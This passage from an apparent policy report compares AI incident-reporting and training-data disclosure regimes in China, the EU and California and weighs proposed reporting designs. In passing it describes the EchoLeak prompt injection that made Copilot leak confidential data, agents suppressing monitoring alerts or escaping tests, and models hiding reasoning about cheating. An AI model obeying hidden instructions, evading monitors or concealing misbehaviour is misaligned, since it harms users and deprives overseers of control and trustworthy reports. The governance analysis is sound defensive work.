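The Measures do not explain how a company should prove that its data came from lawful sources, but technical standards do. The first was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, and keeps the same main figures for training data.

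*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the successor a "recommended standard". Pi and colleagues say it serves as the benchmark for filing a large model, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number, even though "recommended" suggests it is optional.

The most detailed rules on records are in a companion standard that took effect the same day, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

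| Where the data came from | What the company must record |
|---|---|
| A website | The web address |
| Another organisation or person | The dataset's name, who supplied it, and the contract, licence or other authorisation |
| Users of a service | Their authorisation, the service's name and an identifier for each user |
| Another AI model, if used for fine-tuning | The model's provider and version, the date and an identifier for the data |

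Companies must also label each sample from the web with its own address or that of the page it came from. These records are far more detailed than a European summary, in which the owner of a small recipe website could not find her site. A Chinese developer's records should list each page taken from her site, but she has no right to see them.

The 2024 document recommended that companies publish a summary of the parts of their data that involve intellectual property, and answer outsiders' questions about what they had used. The 2025 standard dropped both recommendations from its section on intellectual property. It still requires a channel for complaints, but the website's owner may have no way of finding out which developer to complain to.

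### Excluding a whole source

Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", the company may not use the source. It must check again after collecting the data. For example, if a company samples 1,000 articles from a newspaper's archive and finds prohibited content in 60 of them, or 6%, it may not use any of the archive.

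The effect of this rule depends on what counts as one source. The 2025 standard gives a domain name, a supplier and an open dataset as examples. But the companion standard requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. If each domain were a separate source, a developer could train on text from at most 100 websites, far too few for a large language model. Developers presumably treat a large collection of web pages as a single source. The 5% limit would then apply to the collection as a whole, and a website full of prohibited material could pass as a small part of it.

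Companies must then filter all their data for prohibited content, using methods such as keywords, AI classifiers and human checks, before training on it.

### Testing a sample of the data

To assess the filtering, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from each type of data, such as text or images. At least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of those items must pass.

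The 2024 document had the same figures but let developers draw the 4,000 items from all their training data combined, so a developer with far more text than images might have checked hardly any images. It also listed the test among its requirements, whereas the 2025 standard puts the test in an appendix marked "for reference".

At least 3,840 of the 4,000 items checked by hand must pass, so up to 160 may fail. If 5% of a dataset is bad, a sample of that size should contain about 200 bad items. The number will usually vary by about 14 in either direction, so it will rarely fall to the 160 needed to pass.

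| Share of the dataset that is bad | Bad items expected in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 160 | About 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | About 7% |
| 5% | 200 | About 0.2% |

The hand check is therefore good at distinguishing a dataset that is 3% bad from one that is 5% bad, assuming the checkers recognise every bad item. A dataset that is 4% bad would pass about half the time. The 2024 document let companies do the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. If a dataset that was 4% bad failed, the company could quietly draw a second sample. Over two draws, the chance of passing at least once would be about 77%.

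The software check has a stricter limit and a much larger sample. For a dataset of a billion items, it covers 100 million, so chance has little effect on the result. The result depends on how well the software recognises prohibited content. A dataset with 3% prohibited content should fail, but it will pass if the software misses half of that content and finds only 1.5%.

### What the sample misses

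Neither check is much use against material that is rare but dangerous. Suppose one item in 100,000 gives instructions for making a nerve agent. A dataset of a billion items would contain 10,000 of them, but a sample of 4,000 items would miss them all about 96% of the time. Even if the checkers found one, it would count as only one of the 160 failures allowed. For the same reason, the checks would probably miss a small number of documents that an attacker had planted to corrupt a model. The companion standard recommends looking for planted documents, but this part of the assessment is optional.

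Checkers also cannot tell from an item itself whether the developer had permission to use it. Copyright infringement is on the list of risks, so in principle an infringing item should fail. But a page from a novel reads the same whether the developer licensed the book or downloaded a pirated copy, so someone has to look up the contract or licence. The companion standard has a separate check in which an assessor takes at least 1,000 items and looks at whether the company identified and dealt with the main intellectual-property risks. The assessor is checking the company's own paperwork, so the assessor may also miss copyright owners the company overlooked.

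### Content control

The prohibited content comes from the 2025 standard's list of 31 risks, 29 of which count towards the 5% limit. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the country's image, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongs, violations of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

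Many of these are ordinary safety concerns, including privacy and discrimination, which a European regulator would share. But censorship is a main purpose of the rules. The Carnegie Endowment called information control a central goal of China's three most important AI regulations, including the draft of the Interim Measures. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) likens the approach to dictating the ingredients of a dish and then tasting it before anyone is served.

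The standard's guidance on keyword lists gives priority to the first group of risks, which includes political ones. A company's list should have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each risk in that group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The guidance sets no minimum for privacy or copyright. The 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

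Combining all these risks in one pass rate also makes the results hard to interpret. A source that fails because it is full of pornography is treated the same as one that fails for criticising the government. A Chinese developer might be unable to use a foreign newspaper's archive even if it is accurate and legally licensed.

Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials fear heavy regulation would leave China behind in AI, but that the authorities had still removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

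### Reporting after release

Article 14 of the Interim Measures also requires a kind of incident report. A company that discovers illegal content must stop its service from generating or spreading it, correct the model, such as by retraining it, and report the content to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. The article sets no deadline for either report. Because reporting depends on illegality, a company might have to report a political joke that injured nobody, but not bad medical advice that was lawful and put someone in hospital.

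Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have also had to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025). DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) shows that these rules cover harm from software failures as well as attacks. They could therefore apply to a serious breakdown at a chatbot company, but not to a harmful answer that damages no network, system or data.

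### What officials have done with the records

Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of approved services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions built on filed models had completed the simpler registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 filings by the end of 2025. Larger figures usually come from a separate register of algorithms, in which Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in November 2025.

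In September and October 2026, the CAC approved 133 services, more than two a day. Pi and colleagues doubt whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Some local governments also have an interest in seeing companies succeed. Shenzhen, for example, offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

The CAC does punish companies for what their products do. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. These figures cover products and content, so they are not evidence that officials used the training-data records.

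The CAC does not appear to have published any finding or penalty based on those records. Its lists of approved algorithms give only basic details, such as each one's provider and purpose. Its notice on generative AI omits the number of rejected applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers stop companies from using bad data or approve nearly everyone who completes the paperwork.

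## How the regimes compare and which designs have been proposed

The ten cases differ in what triggers a report, who reads it and what the reader may do with it. The table gives the main rule for each case, using CIRCIA as the example for cybersecurity and SB 53 as the example for the state laws. The 2026 agent incidents have their own row because authorities had to respond to them while it was unclear which rules applied.

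| Case | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Protection | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | Accidents and listed events; near misses voluntarily | Immediately, with a written accident report in 10 days | NTSB; NASA for voluntary reports | Public findings; voluntary reports without names | No penalty for most honest mistakes that pilots report to NASA | Investigations, advice, alerts |
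| Medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | FDA | Mostly public | A report is not an admission | Recalls, mostly started by manufacturers |
| Automated vehicles | Crashes with the system on at or just before impact | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Public, with some details withheld | Confidentiality for three items | Investigations, recalls, daily fines |
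| Cybersecurity (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | Substantial incidents, ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | CISA | Confidential | Courts cannot use the report as evidence, and regulators mostly cannot act on it | Warnings to others, subpoenas |
| EU general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Confidential | A report is not an admission | Information requests, evaluations, fines |
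| State laws (SB 53) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Cal OES | Confidential, with a yearly summary | Exempt from public-records law | Penalties up to $1 million |
| 2026 agent incidents | Disputed | Disputed | AI Office for one incident | Accounts by companies and researchers | None specific | Information requests, a subpoena, a lawsuit |
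| EU training-data summary | Release of a model | By release, with later updates | The public; AI Office for a fuller file | Public summary, confidential file | Broad ranges, little on licensed data | Corrections, fines |
| California's AB 2013 | Release or substantial update | Before release | The public | Public | None for trade secrets | Possible state lawsuits |
| China's training-data records | Launch of a public service | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Confidential | Officials may not leak trade secrets | Refusal or suspension |

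In the older regimes, confidential reports usually help people outside the agency that receives them, because NASA and CISA can use the reports to warn others. But a confidential report to the AI Office or Cal OES may help nobody outside the authority.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses incident reporting on five points: whether an official channel exists, whether the law requires reports, whether those reports cover near misses, whether institutions share what they receive, and whether officials have published records of specific incidents since 2024. California and the EU do well on the first two but have published almost nothing about the incidents reported to them.

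### Harm only, or near misses too

Wei and Heim describe four stages on the way to harm. An AI agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in emails, for example, is a hazard. When a company connects the agent to its inbox, the hazard becomes a situation, because outsiders can now exploit it. If the agent then follows an emailed instruction to send out customer files but a firewall blocks the transfer, that is a near miss. If the files get out, that is a harm event. Under the EU's definition, only a harm event can be a serious incident, although another developer could learn just as much about the flaw from the first three stages.

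The main argument for including near misses is their number. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. If AI were similar, a developer with one harmful incident a year could have up to 300 near misses a year to learn from. Dixon and Frase (2025) count near misses as incidents in *AI Incidents*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase would make reporting compulsory for all incidents, however minor.

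Requiring companies to report near misses goes too far for a first law. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, and people can disagree about what could have happened. Companies have exploited this kind of vagueness. Wei and Heim recount that when NHTSA's rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers or argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later issued a recall for the problems NHTSA had identified.

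A list of reportable events would be harder to evade. Airlines must report a landing on a taxiway whether or not anyone thinks it was dangerous. A similar list for AI developers might include an agent leaving its test environment, an agent switching off its monitoring, and an outsider copying a model's weights. Under that list, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion as soon as it learned of the intrusion, without first deciding how much harm had been done.

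A list of reportable events will miss failures that nobody has thought of. Wei and Heim leave open whether AI rules should use lists, outcomes, system behaviours or breaches of procedure. Bommasani and colleagues suggest compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, with more documentation for more serious incidents. A short compulsory list with a voluntary channel for everything else would fit that advice, and officials could add a type of event to the list once enough voluntary reports described it.

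Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a failure that keeps recurring is one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise. If the same flaw makes an agent delete files for 5,000 customers, filing 5,000 reports would waste time, but a single report could make the problem look small. Requiring one report that states the number of events would avoid both problems. The FDA's experience with summary reports suggests that someone has to check that number.

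### What a report should contain

Dixon and Frase want every mandatory report to cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, who was affected, and the circumstances. Their categories for harm include how often it occurs, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether people had a choice about using the system. These details would help researchers compare incidents. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that when a company first reports an incident, it may not know how many people it has harmed or whether the harm can be undone.

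Their own template deals with this by letting companies mark each date and each count of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The authority gives the incident a number, which links the first report to later ones. Companies describe what the system visibly did in one field and the suspected causes in another, so that a guess about the cause doesn't affect the description of the event.

Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's appointment records and the developer learns of it the next day. In its first report, the developer could give the model's name and version, state that the agent deleted the records, mark the start date as known and the number of patients affected as unknown, and tick "deployment context" as a suspected factor. Two weeks later, it could file a follow-up under the same number, saying that the hospital had given the agent permission to delete files it only needed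 to read.

The template also resolves a small ambiguity in the European Commission's form, which has a field for the incident's end date but doesn't define whether that means the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues define it as the day the system returned to normal. Their template is less suited to near misses because the reporter must select a type of harm. A developer whose agent had escaped a test without hurting anyone would probably have to tick "other".

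A form still gives only an outline of an incident, and when an agent is involved, the cause is often hard to find among thousands of steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent used its information, such as overlooking an error message. The paper uses this last term only to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

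Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what could happen but not why the assistant complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's, or recognized the difference and obeyed anyway. A developer trying to prevent the same thing would need to know which, and only the logs could help determine that.

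Ezell and colleagues therefore divide the evidence between the report and a store that the company keeps for investigators.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts relevant to the incident | All inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and version, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, and a log of changes between versions |
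| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent tried to do with them, what they returned and any errors |

This division is sensible because most incidents will never need a full investigation, but it works only if the logs still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. The RubyGems case came to light about four months after the event, when a developer that kept its own agents' logs for only 30 days would no longer have had the relevant ones. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do risky work, such as making purchases or financial decisions.

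The model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat on a test, but it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the misbehaviour. Investigators should treat the reasoning as one piece of evidence and compare it with what the agent did.

### Who should receive reports and who should investigate

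The main argument for sending incident reports to a regulator is that it can make a company fix a problem. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) takes this argument furthest. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have to prepare a "national security case". It would then notify a government agency of incidents. The agency would help to change developers' safety and security procedures, so one company's report could lead to better protection at others. But a company would have more reason not to report incidents if doing so could give officials a say in its engineering decisions.

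A neutral collector, like NASA in aviation, avoids this problem. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto (2025) asks Congress to set up a voluntary national hub for reports on AI. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly want developers to share safety information with trusted people in government and industry. Trust alone may not make such a scheme work. Wei and Heim note that some railroads left NASA's rail scheme because they thought it ineffective. A collector for AI would have to send developers useful warnings early on, or they would stop reporting.

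An independent investigator, by contrast, takes a few important incidents and works out why they happened. CSET recommends creating such an agency for AI, to uncover facts that are not apparent when a company files its report. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* had already proposed an investigative safety board, alongside compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting. According to Wei and Heim, companies cooperate with the NTSB partly because doing so gives them access to information about the accident. AI developers might cooperate for the same reason, but an AI board should not depend on it. The board would need a statute giving it the legal powers and independence that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

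These bodies can coexist, as they do in aviation, and using several sources finds more incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of such collisions. Most reports came through one system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed.

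Ordinary users are unlikely to report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. For AI, this means many complaints will go to the company that runs the app, which may not have built the model. Sidhu and colleagues found that only six of the 11 developers whose published safety policies they reviewed explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. Reports from people matter even where software does most of the monitoring. In a study of failures in generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

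*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents should also file reports. These reports could help when an agent meets another company's agent behaving badly and no person is watching. They would be a poor way to learn about an agent's own misconduct, since some of OpenAI's agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Having many reporting channels causes confusion, as American companies have found with 52 federal requirements on cyber incidents. One solution is a shared desk like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, where staff take reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and pass each one to the right agency. A similar desk for AI could send reports of wrong diagnoses to the FDA and reports of stolen model weights to CISA. It would have to tell people before they file which agencies will see their report, because a promise of confidentiality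 would offer little protection if the desk forwarded everything to a regulator.

### Who gets to see the secrets

Most rules on training data require either a vague public statement or a detailed file that only officials can read. Proposed designs add two other options.

| Level of access | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The details that rivals could copy | Readers cannot check it and may learn little |
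| Confidential file | Secrets from rivals and the public | Outsiders cannot tell whether officials read it or acted on it |
| Delayed release | A weakness until developers have fixed it | People at risk go unwarned in the meantime |
| Inspection on site | Logs and models that never leave the building | Few people can look, and others cannot repeat their work |

A public summary works for useful facts that are harmless to reveal, such as a crawler's name, but works badly for those that are commercially valuable, such as which source made a model good at engineering.

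A confidential file could be more useful if officials used it to answer questions. A novelist, for example, needs to know only whether her books are on a developer's list, and an authority could tell her that without publishing the list. The AI Office does not currently offer this service.

Delayed release comes from computer security. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general information about risks but withhold the details of a specific weakness until the companies that can fix it have had notice. With ordinary software, the delay ends when the weakness is patched. But Wei and Heim explain that failures in AI models are probabilistic and engineers cannot always patch them. A developer could therefore say for years that a fix was not ready, so the rule should set a latest date for publication.

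Because some evidence is too sensitive to send anywhere, Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators of severe incidents work at the developer's premises or get special access to the model's internals. They could then rerun the same version of the model under the same conditions. This would have been useful after the Hugging Face intrusion, because a written report cannot show whether the agents would do it again. It is also the most expensive option and requires investigators with rare skills. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that if only a small group sees the details, that group must be held to account, for instance by requiring it to publish part of the data or report regularly on trends.

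### Does it pay a company to report?

Suppose a developer discovers an incident nobody else knows about, and reporting it would cost the company $10 million in lost reputation. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that the authority finds out and fines it F dollars. The expected cost of silence is p × F, so reporting is cheaper only if p × F is more than $10 million.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million. California caps the penalty for not reporting at $1 million, so a company that considered only money would never report, even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. Facing that fine, the company would save money on average by reporting whenever the chance of discovery was above about 0.8%.

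The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Assumptions | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine | Never |
| $1.2 billion fine | 0.8% |
| $12 million fine, 1% of that EU maximum | 83% |
| $1 million fine, but a confidential report costs the company only $100,000 | 10% |
| $1 million fine, plus $50 million in lost reputation if a cover-up comes out | 20% |

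The third row matters because companies usually pay less than the maximum fine, and the Commission has yet to fine anyone for failing to report an AI incident. The fourth row suggests that even a small fine could be enough to make companies report under California's law. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so a company may lose far less than $10 million by filing one. This is a practical reason to keep reports confidential, apart from protecting trade secrets.

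This calculation leaves out repeat violations. If a company hides 20 incidents, California could seek up to $20 million. The first report probably causes most of the damage to a company's reputation, so reporting all 20 might still cost $10 million. If it did, and if one discovery would expose all 20, reporting would be cheaper than hiding them whenever the chance of discovery was above 50%.

Legal liability can discourage honest reporting or encourage it. If reporting honestly also meant paying victims $110 million in damages, the threshold in the EU example would rise from 0.8% to about 9%, even if the victims would also sue after a cover-up came out. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in court. But companies can also be penalized for concealment, as when Cruise paid a criminal fine for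 a false report.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, perhaps more than inspectors can. More than 100 people at Cruise knew what its taxi had done, and any one of them could have reported it. Reputation may matter most, since Cruise's fines were trivial compared with the loss of its permits. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals would have similar reasons to fear being caught lying.

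This calculation assumes that the company already knows about the incident, but a company can also avoid finding out, which makes the problem worse. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A higher fine for not reporting would not change this, and might encourage it, unless the law also required developers to monitor their systems and keep the logs.

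### The case against broad duties

The simplest objection to incident reporting is its cost. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a company pays for a report only when something has gone wrong, and that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. This answers the objection well for paperwork but less well for monitoring, because a developer has to watch its systems all the time to catch a rare incident. However, a developer that does not watch its agents imposes costs on other people, as Hugging Face found.

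Trivial reports are a more serious worry. If a chatbot handled a billion conversations a day and software flagged one in 10,000 as possibly harmful, there would be 100,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, the developer would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days to read them. If the law required it to forward every alert, the authority would need the same number. Experienced agencies avoid this by filtering. In international nuclear reporting, which Wei and Heim describe, countries run their own systems and pass on only the incidents that others could learn from. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* likewise calls for ways to screen out spurious reports and analyse the rest at scale. AI can do much of this sorting, but someone should regularly check a random sample of what it discards, since a new kind of failure may look trivial at first.

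Reports can also leak, and an authority that collected working methods for defeating safeguards, along with logs of private conversations, would attract hackers. Wei and Heim observe that people need to share safety hazards to learn from them, but that sharing security weaknesses creates risks, so the two may need separate handling. Removing names from the logs gives only limited protection, because attackers can sometimes work out who the people were, according to research cited by Sidhu and colleagues. It would be better for the report to contain only an outline and for the developer to keep the full logs until an investigator asks for them, so that anyone who broke into the authority's database would get much less.

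A broad duty would burden small companies most, because a lawyer and a compliance officer cost about the same whether a firm has 30 employees or 30,000. The usual solution is a threshold such as SB 53's $500 million in revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company can release a very capable model. It would be better to require a short notice from every developer after a severe incident, and a full analysis of the cause only from large ones. Bommasani and colleagues also raise the possibility of excusing developers from some requirements if they test their models well before release and publish a summary of the results. That seems a mistake for incident reports, because their purpose is to catch problems that the tests missed.

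A sceptic could accept all these replies and still doubt that reporting is the best use of the money. Wei and Heim did not weigh the overall costs and benefits of reporting, and they allow that other policies might do more for learning or accountability. But Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that testing before release cannot replace reports from actual use. This is a strong reason to have some way of hearing about failures, but a weaker reason to make companies report every one.
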